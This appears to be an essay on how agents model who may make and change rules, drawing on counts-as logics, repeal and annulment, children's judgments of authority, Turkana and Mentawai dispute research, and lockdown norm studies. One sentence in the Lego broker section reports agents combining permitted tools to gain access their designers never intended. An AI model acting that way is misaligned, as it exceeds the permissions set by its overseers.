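Hohfeld's scheme describes the relations between parties but doesn't explain how a physical act can change a duty. The philosopher John Searle proposed that institutions consist of *counts-as rules* with the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, raising a hand at an auction counts as making a bid.

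*Revisiting Constitutive Rules* distinguishes rules under which an act creates a new state of affairs from rules it treats as only definitions. A raised hand creates a bid that did not exist before, whereas a bike counts as a vehicle without anyone having to act. Both kinds of rule matter in the cooperative. Whether a cello counts as noise is a question of classification, but a notice that counts as a change of hours changes the hours.

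Counting as something also differs from causing it, and *A dynamic logic of institutional actions* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard) builds this distinction into its logic. Raising a hand at an auction may cause a rival to sigh whatever the rules are, but it counts as a bid only because the auction has a rule that makes it one.

Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot turned this idea into a logic of institutionalised power in 1996. Its central formula is

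Eₓ A ⇒ₛ Eₓ B

For the board's notice, the symbols mean the following:

- x is the agent who acts, here the board.
- A is something that anyone can observe, such as a signed notice hanging in the glass case.
- Eₓ A means that x brings A about, so the board puts the notice up.
- B is the institutional result, in this case that quiet begins at eleven.
- s is the institution, here the cooperative.
- ⇒ₛ means "counts in s as".

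The whole formula means that, in the cooperative, the board's putting up the notice counts as the board's moving the hour to eleven. Jones and Sergot use a further symbol, Dₛ, for what is official in the institution. The logic then allows this step for any A and B:

(A ⇒ₛ B) → (A → Dₛ B)

The plain arrow is the ordinary "if ... then" of logic. So if A counts as B in s, and A happens, then B is official in s.

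Jones and Sergot needed a special arrow because the ordinary one is true whenever its first half is false. If a tenant never posts a notice, the sentence "if he posts a notice, quiet begins at midnight" is true in ordinary logic, and so is the same sentence about three in the afternoon. The ordinary arrow would therefore give him the power to set any quiet hours, just because he never posts a notice. The special arrow holds only if the institution has a rule that connects the act with the result. The small s names the institution, since the same ceremony can count as a marriage in a church but not in the state around it.

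### Three notices

In this notation, the board's row of powers becomes a single rule. Posting a signed notice counts in the cooperative as setting a new hour if the board posts it, a majority has voted for it, it allows 14 days, and the new hour lies between nine and midnight. A separate rule makes a resolution by two thirds of the members count as changing the statutes. An agent can check each notice against these rules.

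On 10 March the board votes four to one to move the start of quiet from ten to eleven, and on 12 March it posts a notice that the change will apply from 1 April. The notice meets every condition, so the official hour becomes eleven on 1 April. Playing a cello at half past ten on 25 March would still be a breach.

On 5 April the board decides unanimously to regulate bicycles as well, and it posts a notice three weeks ahead. It follows the procedure correctly, but only a resolution of the cooperative's members can extend the board's powers. The official rules therefore stay the same, no matter how many board members sign.

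On 20 April the chairman posts a notice on the board's letterhead, moving the hour to midnight starting 1 May. The board may set the hour, and midnight is within its limits. But the board never voted, and the chairman gave only eleven days' notice, so the official hour remains eleven.

The bicycle notice and the midnight notice both fail, but the agent should make different forecasts for them. The board can fix the midnight notice on its own by voting and waiting two weeks, so the agent should consider a later hour quite likely by the end of May. The bicycle rule needs the support of two thirds of the members, and the board's unanimity is only weak evidence of that support.

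King, Dignum and Jonker adopt the same all-or-nothing principle in *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* (2016). In their system, only legal rule changes take place, and the institution then carries on as usual. This describes what is official, but the neighbours may still obey the chairman even when a change is illegal.

### Repeal and annulment

Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre showed in 2004 how counts-as rules can govern changes to the rules themselves, but their system does not represent time. Lawyers need time represented because they distinguish two ways of removing a rule. *Abrogation*, or repeal for the future, ends the rule but leaves at least some of its past effects in place. *Annulment* removes the rule and its past effects, as if the rule had never applied.

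Suppose the members' meeting, annoyed with the board, acts on 1 July. Its decision determines the official hour from then on, and also what the official hour was on an evening in April when the woman played until half past ten.

| Decision on 1 July | Quiet hour on 15 April | Quiet hour on 15 July |
|---|---|---|
| The board may not set any more hours | Eleven | Eleven |
| Quiet begins at ten again from today | Eleven | Ten |
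| The board has had no power over hours since 1 January | Ten | Ten |

If the meeting takes away the board's power only for the future, the board's earlier decision still stands. An agent that deleted the power and everything that depended on it would wrongly put the hour back to ten. But if the meeting backdates its decision to January, the hour does go back to ten, and the cello playing on 15 April becomes a breach eleven weeks after it happened.

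The agent must therefore track two dates, the date of the conduct and the date from which it looks back at the rules. If asked in June what the quiet hour was on 15 April, it should answer eleven, but if asked in July, after an annulment, it should answer ten. Governatori and Rotolo represent this with two timelines, one within each version of the legal system and one across versions. They use *defeasible logic*, in which a rule supports a conclusion unless something stronger defeats it. *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic*, their earlier work with Palmirani and others, used the same logic for conflicts between changes that take effect at different times.

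Governatori and Rotolo first tried methods that logicians had developed for revising a set of beliefs, and concluded that they were inadequate. This is understandable, because someone who gives up a belief normally gives up whatever rested on it alone, whereas debts and duties may remain valid after the rule that created them is repealed. In *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic*, Rotolo (2010) softened the conclusion, finding that ideas from one branch of revision theory can, with some restrictions, capture significant aspects of annulment and repeal.

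### When the rules decide who may change them

King and colleagues combine counts-as rules with the two timelines. They write a change as mod(op, id, t), where op is either "activate" or "deactivate", id identifies a rule, and t is the time from which the change applies. Every successful change starts a new version of the institution, with its own account of the past. If t is earlier than the vote, this account differs from the old version's.

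In one of their examples, parliament enacts a rule that anyone who builds a fence must paint it white. Somebody builds a fence and so has a duty to paint it. The monarch then cancels the rule with effect from the day parliament made it, and the duty disappears. Finally, parliament strips the monarch of the power to cancel rules, with effect from the beginning. That undoes the cancellation, and the owner has to paint the fence after all. The duty disappeared and returned without another vote on fences, so an agent that followed only the rules about fences would miss the reason.

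Ordinary rules can also affect who holds power. Ada and Bertrand form a two-person government that can change a rule if both vote for the change and neither is a criminal. They enact a rule that people who are found guilty become criminals, and a court then finds Bertrand guilty. When they vote to repeal the rule, the vote has no effect because Bertrand is now a criminal.

In a more realistic case, a British resident belongs to a business partnership in Jersey, and a rule requires him to pay tax. After a court case, the government replaces the rule with a narrower one, backdated so that he never owed the tax. It then reintroduces the tax for the future only, and later tries to restore the original rule with effect from the start. If the government's power has no limits, he owes the old tax again.

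King and colleagues then add a limit based on the European Convention on Human Rights, so that a change fails if it creates a past obligation that the previous version did not contain. The government's last move deactivates the current tax rule, which succeeds because it creates no past obligation, and reactivates the original rule, which fails because it would create one. This leaves the country with no rule for this tax. A real court might well treat the two parts as inseparable and reject both, so an authority model should record whether an institution allows a decision to take effect in part.

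### A broker, a creditor and a box of Lego

These logics assume that whoever holds a power can use it. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its example simplifies a real dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection. An owner leaves goods with a broker, who has the power to sell them once the owner gives the instruction. The owner may end the arrangement. A creditor of the broker may trigger the broker's bankruptcy and then seize the goods.

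Marino and colleagues keep two records. One is a *Petri net*, a diagram in which actions use up tokens and produce new ones. The broker can sell only if there are tokens for the goods, an active mandate and the owner's instruction, and a sale uses up the token for the goods. The other record lists each person's current powers and duties, with rules for how each action switches them on or off.

An agent has the *ability* to act if the net assigns the action to it and all the necessary tokens are present. An action is *realisable* if it is possible now or could become possible later. The paper's two tests connect these ideas with the list of powers and duties. In simplified form, where each power or duty covers one action t by an agent a, they are:

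- *Formal institutional legitimacy*: if a can do t now, then a has the power to do t.
- *Operational groundedness*: if a has a power or duty to do t, then t is realisable by a.

A situation that passes both tests is *aligned*. At the start, the broker has a power to sell but must wait for the owner's instruction. This is still grounded, because the instruction may come. Other sequences of events produce mismatches.

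| What happens | What remains afterwards | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| The broker sells the goods | The broker's power to sell goods that are gone | Ungrounded power |
| The owner gives the instruction, then the broker goes bankrupt before selling | The broker's ability to sell, although the power has ended | Illegitimate ability |
| After the instruction and the bankruptcy, the creditor seizes the goods | The broker's duty to sell goods that are gone | Ungrounded duty |

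These mismatches can appear even when everyone follows the rules, because they depend on the order in which several people act.

Marino and colleagues prove that changing the list of powers and duties never changes what anyone can do. If the broker's power to sell is removed only on paper, the broker can still sell the Lego. To remove an illegitimate ability, a designer has to change the operations, for example by making bankruptcy use up the mandate the broker needs in order to sell. To remove an ungrounded power or duty, the designer has to add a rule that ends it, such as one that cancels the power to sell after a sale. A designer could also pass the tests by giving the broker the missing power, but Marino and colleagues rule this out unless there is an independent reason for it, because it might legitimise a mistake.

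The paper is concerned with software agents. It cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got into the AI platform Hugging Face as a sign that agents with permission to use certain tools may combine them to gain access the designers never intended. Someone who only observes a group can instead use the tests as a list of cases where conduct is poor evidence of the rules. For example, a broker who fails to sell after a seizure still has a duty to sell. The newcomer in the simulated orchard made a related mistake when it saw the farmer fail to pay the cleaner and inferred that the farmer had no duty to pay.

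Marino and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not determine whether an act without power has its intended effect, which is the question that matters most to a forecaster. For example, it does not settle whether the buyer owns the Lego if the bankrupt broker sells it anyway. The rules update the list of powers and duties no matter who acts, and the test of legitimacy only flags the lack of power. If the noticeboard were part of such a net, the teenager's notice would change the quiet hours just as the board's does. The framework therefore needs a counts-as rule with conditions, like those of King and colleagues, to decide which acts succeed. Groundedness is also a weak assurance, since it requires only that a holder might be able to act at some point.

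### Rules that amend themselves

The members' meeting can change the statutes by a two-thirds majority, a rule that is itself in the statutes. Suppose the members use this rule to require a unanimous vote for all future changes. The new rule is valid because two thirds voted for it, even though that vote would not be enough under the new rule.

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross saw a puzzle in the article of Denmark's constitution that sets out how to amend the constitution. If the article is the highest rule and Parliament and voters use it to adopt an incompatible replacement, then the argument for the replacement has a conclusion that contradicts its premise. Hart replied in 1964 that there is no contradiction because the two rules hold at different times. The old procedure applies until people use it to introduce a new one, and the new one applies afterwards. Ross wasn't satisfied,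 and in 1969 he proposed that an unwritten rule stands above the article. This rule tells people to obey the authority the article sets up until that authority names a successor, and then to obey the successor.

Hart's answer is enough for most forecasts, because an agent that dates its entries can replace "two thirds" with "unanimous" on the day of the vote. But his answer doesn't help with backdated changes. King and colleagues describe a parliament that votes to remove its own power to deactivate rules, with effect from a time before the vote. If the vote succeeded, parliament would have had no power to hold it, so it cannot have succeeded. Their method searches for a history that is consistent with the changes made in it. If there are several, it ranks highest those in which more changes succeed, starting with the earliest. In this case, the vote fails in the only consistent history.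 If parliament had given up the power only from that day on, the vote would have succeeded.

In Nomic, a game by the philosopher Peter Suber that first appeared in 1982, players take turns proposing changes to the rules and vote on each proposal. They can change even how they vote, score and win. Some of the starting rules are immutable until the players vote unanimously to make them mutable. If the rules become so tangled that a player can't complete a turn, that player wins. In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), Suber argued that using a rule to amend itself may defy logic and still be lawful, because people accept the result.

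If Suber is right, no consistency check can settle what happens after a paradoxical change. King and colleagues' parliament would keep its power under their method, but a real parliament might lose it if everyone behaved as though the vote had worked. In Nomic, an agent that treated any entry in its table as permanent, including the entry on how to change the table, could make good forecasts for many rounds and then fail when the players voted to change that entry.

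### One table or several

So far the cooperative has had one table of powers that everyone is supposed to share. Marino and colleagues likewise assume a single list of powers and duties for the whole system, with all conflicts already removed. *Models of Law*, an article in the University of Illinois Law Review, rejects this picture and describes a legal system as a network of institutions, each with its own ultimate rule of recognition and its own view of which other institutions to heed. The institutions form a system because each takes account of what the others produce.

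In the article's example, the United States, officials accept that the Constitution binds them all but disagree strongly about what it requires, so Congress and the Supreme Court may work from different accounts of each other's powers. After Justice Scalia died in 2016, Republican leaders in the Senate announced that they would not consider any nominee of President Obama's. The Constitution provides that the president "shall appoint" judges with the Senate's advice and consent, which can be read as either allowing the Senate to do nothing or requiring it to act. A single table of powers would have to use one reading. A forecaster could leave the question open and consider what the Senate's leaders believed, since nobody else could hold the hearings.

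*Models of Law* also distinguishes the levels at which people can disagree. In its example, three friends are playing Monopoly, and one points out that, according to the booklet, a property that a player declines to buy goes to auction. The others have never played that way. The friends may argue about which rule makes the game better, who should decide (such as the publisher, the majority or the host), and why any of these should have the last word. An agent that recorded only "the players disagree about auctions" would not know whether a vote could end the dispute, because a vote could not end it if the players disagree about whether votes count.

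Keeping a separate table for every institution takes a lot of work and is often unnecessary. According to the article, a model can leave out jailers if the courts' orders completely determine what they do. Defenders of a single rule of recognition can also argue that two institutions may share a test but apply it differently. The agent can therefore reasonably start with one table and split it when two institutions act on incompatible views of who may do what.

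The chairman's midnight notice could be such an occasion. The caretaker might regard the vote and the 14 days as formalities, while most members consider them essential. If somebody complains about a cello at half past eleven on 2 May, an agent would do better to use the caretaker's view of the board's powers to predict whether he will send the neighbour away, and the members' view to predict whether they will overturn his decision at their next meeting.

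## How people track who may make and change rules

People often join new groups and mostly cope, though hardly anyone in a housing cooperative, for example, has drawn up a table of who holds which powers. If people keep track of who may change which rule, they do it less formally than in the logics. They probably start young, because children take orders from parents, teachers and playmates, who have different amounts of authority.

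### Rules that a teacher can lift

In the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues began asking children about acts that hurt somebody, like hitting another child, and acts that break a local arrangement, like calling a teacher by her first name. They typically asked whether the act would still be wrong if the school had no rule against it, if the teacher allowed it, or if it happened in another country. Children tended to answer that hitting would be wrong regardless, but that using first names would be fine if the teacher allowed it. Turiel called rules against the first kind of act *moral* and rules against the second kind *conventional*.

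In a 1980 study, Weston and Turiel told children aged five to eleven about one school that let pupils hit each other and another that let them take off their clothes. Most of the children accepted that a school could allow undressing but not hitting. Judith Smetana found the beginnings of the same distinction in preschool children, who were more likely to say that moral breaches would be wrong even without a rule than to say the same of breaches of convention.

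The question about the teacher's permission comes close to asking about a rule of change. A child who says that the teacher may permit first names but not hitting thinks the teacher has power over one subject but not the other. This answer would fill in the entries for holder and subject matter in the cooperative's table. A child who had only learned which acts lead to a scolding would have no reason to treat the two differently, since teachers scold children for both.

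To study what gives a person authority, Laupa and Turiel (1986) described orders from different people at a school and asked primary-school children whose orders were legitimate. The children accepted orders from another pupil who held a position of authority in the school, and tended to give them priority over orders from an adult who held none, so age alone did not decide who had authority. They mostly rejected an order to let a fight continue, whoever gave it. Laupa and Turiel (1993) found that children thought a head teacher had authority at school but could not give the same orders in a park.

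All these interviews concern what an authority is allowed to do. A child who thinks the head has no authority in the park may still expect other children to obey the head there, because she can phone their parents. The answers are evidence that children represent legitimate authority, but they do not measure v, the probability that others will go along with it.

### A flogging at sea

Critics have mostly attacked Turiel's explanation for the pattern, that children treat only harm, injustice and violations of rights as moral matters. In 1993, Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias asked adults and children in Brazil and Philadelphia about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag or eating a pet dog that a car had killed. Many participants, particularly poorer ones, thought these acts wrong even where local custom allowed them. Shaun Nichols later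 found that people treat disgusting breaches of etiquette similarly. For example, many people think it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his glass before drinking from it, even if the host doesn't object.

Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues (2007) challenged the distinction between moral and conventional rules with harmful acts whose wrongness seemed to depend on time and authority. In an online survey, they described an officer on a cargo ship who whips a sailor for being drunk on duty. About one participant in ten found this acceptable on a modern ship, but about half did when the whipping took place three hundred years ago and was legal and customary. Defenders of the distinction can reply that people may see the older whipping as a justified punishment rather than an injustice. That reply protects the theory, but it makes it harder to say in advance which harms count as moral.

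The flag and flogging examples suggest that a newcomer trying to forecast norms can't work out the limits of the board's powers just from whether each rule forbids something harmful. She has to learn from the group which rules its members regard as open to change. The criticism is less of a problem for the finding that matters more here, that people think some rules depend on an authority's say-so and others do not.

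### Who may change a game

In *Young Children Consider Individual Authority and Collective Agreement When Deciding Who Can Change Rules*, Xin Zhao and Tamar Kushnir (2018) showed children aged four to seven videos of other children playing simple sorting and stacking games. In one version, a single child had started the group's game and set its rule. In another, the players had agreed on the rule together. The participants then judged who could change the rule.

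When one child had set the rule, participants said that this child could change it and the playmates could not. They often explained that the game belonged to that child or that the child was in charge. When the players had agreed on the rule, participants said that no single player could change it, but the group could. Whether participants thought the same player could make the same change therefore depended on how the rule had been made.

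This resembles the test with the board's signature, in which a fact about the members' meeting should change a prediction about the board. Because the games were new to them, participants had no earlier rule changes to go by and had to combine a fact about the rule's origin with some general idea of who may undo which rules. By that standard, four- to seven-year-olds have at least a rudimentary model of authority.

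The experiment doesn't show where the children got the general idea. A five-year-old has spent years in playgrounds where whoever invents a game gets to run it, and she may have generalised from hundreds of quarrels. That would support the view that a general learner can develop an authority model without a special component for it. The experiment also doesn't show that children need such a model to predict their playmates' behaviour. Some would presumably soon learn that nobody listens to Tom about the blocks, even if they had no idea why.

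### Roles as well as minds

Psychologists usually explain how people predict each other's behaviour by saying that they represent each other's beliefs and desires. For example, people who see a man running along a platform infer that he wants to catch the train and thinks it is about to leave. *The Institutional Stance* (Jara-Ettinger and Dunham, 2025) calls this the *mentalistic stance* and argues that people also have an equally powerful *institutional stance*, in which they interpret behaviour through roles and the rule-like expectations attached to them. A passenger can predict that a woman in uniform will ask for tickets without knowing anything about what she believes or wants.

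The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* points out that some norms apply to everyone, while others apply only to certain people, such as those in leadership roles. A newcomer who averaged over everyone's conduct would miss who the second kind applies to. She might conclude that residents sometimes read other people's complaints, when only the caretaker does.

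Jara-Ettinger and Dunham's most distinctive claim is that a *generative grammar* supports the institutional stance. This grammar is a limited set of elements and ways of combining them. It lets people model groups they have never encountered, much as speakers can understand sentences they have never heard. Suppose the cooperative sets up an appeals panel that can overturn the caretaker's decisions about noise but must respect the hours set by the board. Before anyone has seen the panel at work, a resident who has read that one sentence can predict that an appeal against the caretaker's view of the cello has some chance, and that an appeal against the board's eleven o'clock rule has none.

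First-order learners would have to wait for appeals. Leibo and colleagues' theory might still handle the case, because a person who completes patterns also asks what someone in a given position would do. A researcher could distinguish the two accounts by removing the familiar cues. For example, two neighbours could exchange offices at a meeting, so that the former treasurer now settles complaints, while both look and dress as before. An observer who represents the office separately from its holder should transfer her expectations as soon as she hears of the exchange, whereas one who relies on memories of the two neighbours should take longer.

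Jara-Ettinger and Dunham also claim that the stance emerges early in childhood and has precursors in other social species, but that only humans have the full capacity to generate new structures. They think the stance changes the world it describes, because people who can reason about institutions can create and alter them. Their theory of human cognition covers much more than authority. Most roles, such as patient or passenger, confer little power to change rules, so a person could be good at predicting behaviour from roles without knowing who may change the rules.

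### Judging the punishers

Children and cooperatives have schools, courts and governments around them, so their ideas about authority might come from these formal institutions. The Turkana, herders in north-western Kenya, are a better test because they maintain order largely without police or courts. According to *Pastoral conflict in Kenya*, elders take the lead in mediating disputes, small communities generally make decisions together, and village warriors and their age-mates usually enforce duties in defence.

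In such a society, everyone benefits if cowards are punished after a raid, but each man would prefer that somebody else do it, so it is not obvious why anyone does. Economists call a person who leaves the punishing to others a second-order free rider. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, recorded Turkana participants' reactions to short invented cases. The participants wanted to see people punished if they failed to sanction others, as when a warrior did nothing about a coward of his own age group, or if they sanctioned irresponsibly.

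These attitudes are *metanorms*, meaning norms about how norms are interpreted, changed and enforced. Some researchers use the word more narrowly; *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* applies it only to norms about enforcement, such as whether it is proper to confront an offender, gossip about him or avoid him. Metanorms about enforcement are easier for a newcomer to learn by watching, because they are ordinary norms about one kind of conduct, punishing. If a group criticises a man for letting a coward off, a first-order learner can record that like any other complaint. It has far fewer chances to observe a metanorm about change, which shows only when somebody tries to change a norm.

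*Normative Infrastructure Supports Within-Group Adaptation Among the Turkana* (Hadfield, Mathew and Mwangi, 2024) addresses a gap in the theory of cultural evolution, which does not explain well how one group changes its norms quickly when conditions change. The leading explanation of how groups acquire beneficial norms is that groups with better norms outcompete others, and their norms spread. But competition can only spread norms that some group already has. Hadfield and her co-authors propose that competition also acted on the metanorms that structure how a group classifies conduct and enforces its rules. Groups would then have done well if their metanorms kept the rules stable enough to rely on but still let people revise them.

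*Metanorms Generate Stable Yet Adaptable Normative Order in a Politically Decentralized Society*, a December 2025 paper listed by Gillian K. Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, uses vignette experiments with 202 people to identify the metanorms of the Turkana and compare their system with legal order. The paper treats legal order as a broad class of solutions that allow fast innovation without a loss of stability, and it attributes the balance between the two to a society's institutions for resolving disputes.

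A community without a legislature or a written constitution might still change its rules by deciding cases. Turkana communities have councils of elders that hear disputes and often impose fines. Suppose a drought forces a family to water its animals at a well that another family dug. If the council decides that a family may not turn others away in a drought just because it dug the well, it has adjusted the rule while deciding the case. Metanorms about who may sit on the council and what a decision has to take into account would limit how far the council could adjust the rule.

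Vignettes measure what people approve of in an invented case. They do not show that a Turkana herder uses his metanorms to predict what his neighbours will do, or that he would predict less well without them. But if people can say what should happen when somebody tries to change a rule, a newcomer can ask them who has a say in it instead of waiting years for the next change.

However, stated rules may give an incomplete picture. Ohta, an anthropologist who lived among the Turkana, describes people demanding his possessions and asking whether they were mere strangers to him. He found that arguing that his things were his to dispose of had little effect. A newcomer who knew who owned what would still have had trouble predicting who ended up with it.

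Research on another Kenyan group, the Orma, offers a competing account of how norms change. In *Changing Social Norms*, Ensminger examines changes in common property rights, marriage payments, and the rule that people marry outside their clan. These norms changed mainly through bargaining, and the most important source of change was unequal bargaining power. Bargaining power differs from institutional power. A rich herder may get a norm changed because others depend on him, even if no rule entitles him to change it. If the Orma are typical, an agent that recorded only who was entitled to change a norm would often miss the people who could get it changed. It would do better to also record who could refuse an agreement without losing much.

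### A dead cow on Siberut

Authorities are harder to find among the Mentawai, who grow sago and keep pigs and chickens on Siberut, an island off Sumatra. If someone steals a pig, commits adultery or spreads a malicious rumour, the victim can demand a payment called *tulou*. According to a local saying, the payment is one part replacement and one part penalty, so someone who steals one pig owes the value of two.

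*How justice works in a small-scale society* summarises research into how these payments work. In 2017 one of the researchers, who was living among the Mentawai, conducted 199 interviews with 95 people and collected 444 cases, of which 302 were reliable enough to analyse. Only victims, their spouses or their close relatives demanded payment. In four cases the offender refused to pay, and the victim or immediate family seized the offender's property. The researchers found no sign that others shunned offenders who failed to pay, and in about one case in six nobody paid anything.

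Payment was less likely within a clan than between clans, with odds about 0.56 times as high. If 85 per cent of wrongs between clans led to a payment, about 76 per cent of wrongs within clans would. The researchers suggest that relatives have other reasons to go on cooperating, so they have less need of a payment to repair the relationship. They acknowledge that relatives may also be more reluctant to make each other pay.

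The largest dispute in the study began when a man's deer trap killed a neighbour's cow, the only one in the area. About thirty people came to the hearing, which was chaired by two local men who held government posts. The cow's owner demanded two cows, a chainsaw, several pigs and a good deal more. After more than an hour of argument, the officials suggested that he drop his demands for the chainsaw and one of the cows. His eldest son agreed, saying he wanted good relationships. The officials could make suggestions and keep order, but apparently could not impose a settlement.

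Mediators of this kind took part in about half the disputes. Senior elders and shamans mediated more often than other men. People seem to have chosen mediators for their influence rather than their neutrality. Most of the mediators without a government post belonged to neither side's clan, but when the researchers simulated disputes in which people picked elders at random, the share of outsiders in disputes between clans was about the same.

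In Hart's terms, the elders lack the power that a rule of adjudication would give them. The researchers think order among the Mentawai comes less from collective enforcement than from families bargaining over how to treat each other. They could have missed some collective enforcement, because gossip and avoidance are hard to record in interviews about past cases, and they left out disputes that ended in something other than payment or non-payment, such as a counter-attack. Their cases were also mostly private wrongs, such as a stolen chicken, which mainly concerns its owner. Turkana raids depend on every warrior's courage, so the whole community has a stake in punishing cowards. The same people might well treat the two kinds of breach differently.

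The Mentawai still have something like powers. In another case, a man suspected that his great-uncle had stolen his pig and then sold it to him. He said he wanted a replacement but no penalty, and in the end he dropped even that. Hart thought that a group with only rules of conduct would, in the extreme case, have no way for one person to release another from a duty, but here the victim did so in an evening's conversation. It is harder to say whether there is also a rule against outsiders demanding tulou. Perhaps nobody else is entitled to it, or perhaps nobody else would gain by asking. An observer could tell the difference if an outsider asked and people objected.

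A first-order learner would do reasonably well on Siberut. From a few hundred disputes, it could learn the price of a pig, the discount for relatives and how often people refuse, but it would also make some odd mistakes. A Mentawai woman once left a token to announce her visit to a neighbouring community during a burial. Her own community considered this acceptable, but the hosts took offence and demanded tulou, which her brothers paid. An agent that treated every payment as proof of a breach would wrongly conclude that her own community had a norm against what she did.

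An agent's model of authority could be even worse if it were based on the official hierarchy. Dutch and later Indonesian administrators tried to standardise the payments or replace them with other punishments, but had little success in the island's interior. The government-appointed head of the subvillage now helps to settle disputes by Mentawai custom. If he announced a fixed price for pigs, an agent that knew only his title would probably expect people to pay it, while one that had followed the cases, or had asked an elder how the earlier attempts went, would expect them to keep negotiating.

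## How norms respond when an authority changes a rule

The cooperative's statutes ban prams from the ground-floor hallway. Over the years, residents have left a pram there forty times, and a neighbour complained every time. Now the members' meeting repeals the ban with the required two-thirds majority. Nobody doubts the repeal is valid, but a parent who wants to leave a pram downstairs tonight needs to know whether neighbours will still complain.

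### Forty complaints and a repeal

A first-order learner that ignores the meeting can forecast complaints only by counting past cases. Suppose it starts by treating every complaint rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely (a uniform prior). After c complaints in n cases, its forecast is (c + 1)/(n + 2), so forty complaints in forty cases give 41/42, or 98 per cent. If the complaints then stop, the forecast after k more prams is 41/(42 + k), which first falls below one half at the 41st pram without a complaint.

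The learner adapts sooner if it gives older cases less weight. If it multiplies the weight of every past case by 0.9 whenever a new one comes in, the forty complaints count for just under ten, and seven prams without a complaint bring the forecast below one half. But this learner also overreacts when the rule hasn't changed. If the neighbour who usually complains is away for a weekend, one pram without a complaint lowers its forecast from 92 to 83 per cent, whereas the forecast of a learner that weights all cases equally falls only from 98 to 95.

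An agent that models authority can change its forecast after the repeal before anyone has left a pram. Let v be the probability that the neighbours go by the repeal, and assume that they never complain if they do. The forecast probability of a complaint is then (1 − v) × 41/42, which is 10 per cent when v is 0.9 and 59 per cent when v is 0.4. An agent with the lower v still expects a complaint, but a single pram that draws none is enough to change that. If the neighbours were ignoring the repeal, a pram would escape complaint only one time in 42, so the first one to do so raises v from 0.4 to 0.97 and cuts the forecast to 3 per cent.

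The agent learns this fast because it allows for an abrupt change, and a first-order learner can do the same. Suppose that, before each case, the first-order learner gives a 2 per cent chance that the neighbours have switched to some new practice about which it knows nothing. Its forecast of a complaint then drops to roughly three quarters after one pram draws no complaint, and a third after two. The authority model's advantage over such a learner lasts only a case or two, though that may be most of a year if prams are rare. The advantage could even last indefinitely, because if every parent forecast from past complaints, nobody would leave a pram in the hallway and the learner would have no new cases to learn from.

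A wrong value of v can lead to larger forecast errors than ignoring the meeting. The table gives the average error of three forecasts for the first pram after a repeal. The error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a complaint and 0 for silence.

| Forecaster | Neighbours follow nine repeals in ten | Neighbours follow four repeals in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the repeal (forecast 98%) | 0.86 | 0.40 |
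| Assumes v is 0.9 (forecast 10%) | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Assumes v is 0.4 (forecast 59%) | 0.33 | 0.24 |

So knowing who may repeal a rule helps an agent less if it doesn't also know how closely the group follows repeals. No study measures v for housing cooperatives, but several have tracked people's opinions of a behavior before and after an authority changed the rule about it.

### Dinner with friends during a lockdown

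France introduced a new ban during its first Covid lockdown and then repealed it. Casoria, Galeotti and Villeval (2020), in *Perceived Social Norm and Behavior Quickly Adjusted to Legal Changes*, recruited 447 people in Lyon and asked them every week for three months to rate how socially appropriate it was for someone to have invited friends to dinner the week before. Participants could earn money by giving the same answer as the majority, so they had a reason to report what they thought others believed. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

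A dinner held just before the lockdown scored 0.63, and one held in the first week of the lockdown scored −0.65. Seven weeks later, just before the ban ended, the score was still −0.53. It rose to 0.05 in the first week after the ban and then climbed gradually to 0.51 by the sixth week. The ban therefore changed the perceived norm at once, but only about half of the recovery came immediately after the repeal, and the rest took weeks. Conduct recovered faster. On a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (every day), participants' own visits to friends and family fell from 1.60 to 0.16 when the lockdown began, and rose from 0.51 to 1.40 in the first week after it ended. An agent that predicted disapproval from conduct alone that week would have underestimated it.

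President Macron announced on 13 April that the lockdown would end on 11 May, and the ratings barely moved until it ended. A forecaster should therefore date its prediction from the day a change takes effect, as with the board's notice about quiet hours, rather than the day it is announced. Casoria and colleagues also conclude that governments cannot shift norms quickly by appeals alone, since participants still approved of the dinner around the time of Macron's first appeal on 12 March. This evidence is weak because the dinner took place on about 11 March, before the appeal. Participants gave this first rating on 18 March, the day after the lockdown began, and most did not hold the new rule against a host who had acted before it existed.

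The study had no comparison group, and most participants were students with an average age of 24. The pandemic itself could also have changed what people thought of dinner parties. Participants' worry about their own health does not explain the change, because it fell during the first weeks of the lockdown. However, the researchers did not measure worry about infecting others.

*How laws affect the perception of norms* (Galbiati, Henry and colleagues, 2021) compares how British people's answers to a survey changed after the lockdown was announced with how answers changed elsewhere over the same days. The survey covered more than 99,000 people in up to 58 countries between 20 and 30 March 2020. Boris Johnson announced the lockdown on the evening of 23 March, a day after encouraging people to enjoy the parks. The lockdown strengthened people's belief that their compatriots supported the new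 restrictions, by 14.0 points for a curfew, 12.9 for closing shops and 7.4 for banning gatherings. The rise was only 3.1 points for avoiding handshakes, which the lockdown did not directly concern.

Punishment is unlikely to explain much of this. The British police issued fewer than 16,000 fines in three months, at £60 each, compared with more than a million in France at €135. Respondents' own opinions also hardly changed. Before the announcement they underestimated how many of their compatriots favoured these measures, and afterwards they underestimated it less. The law seems to have worked mostly by showing people that others already agreed with them, much as the merchants' guild makes each buyer more confident that the other will join a boycott. If so, v should be lower for a rule that most people privately dislike, and an authority model should include an estimate of private opinion as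 well as a record of earlier announcements.

Repealing a rule can change behavior even when the penalty for breaking it was tiny. *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2021) cites Patricia Funk's finding that turnout fell in four Swiss cantons that abolished the legal duty to vote, although the fine for not voting had mostly been less than a dollar. It also cites laboratory games in which a requirement set by the experimenter kept influencing players after it was lifted. An agent should probably estimate the effects of bans and repeals separately, including how long each takes to change behavior.

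### What the Supreme Court changed

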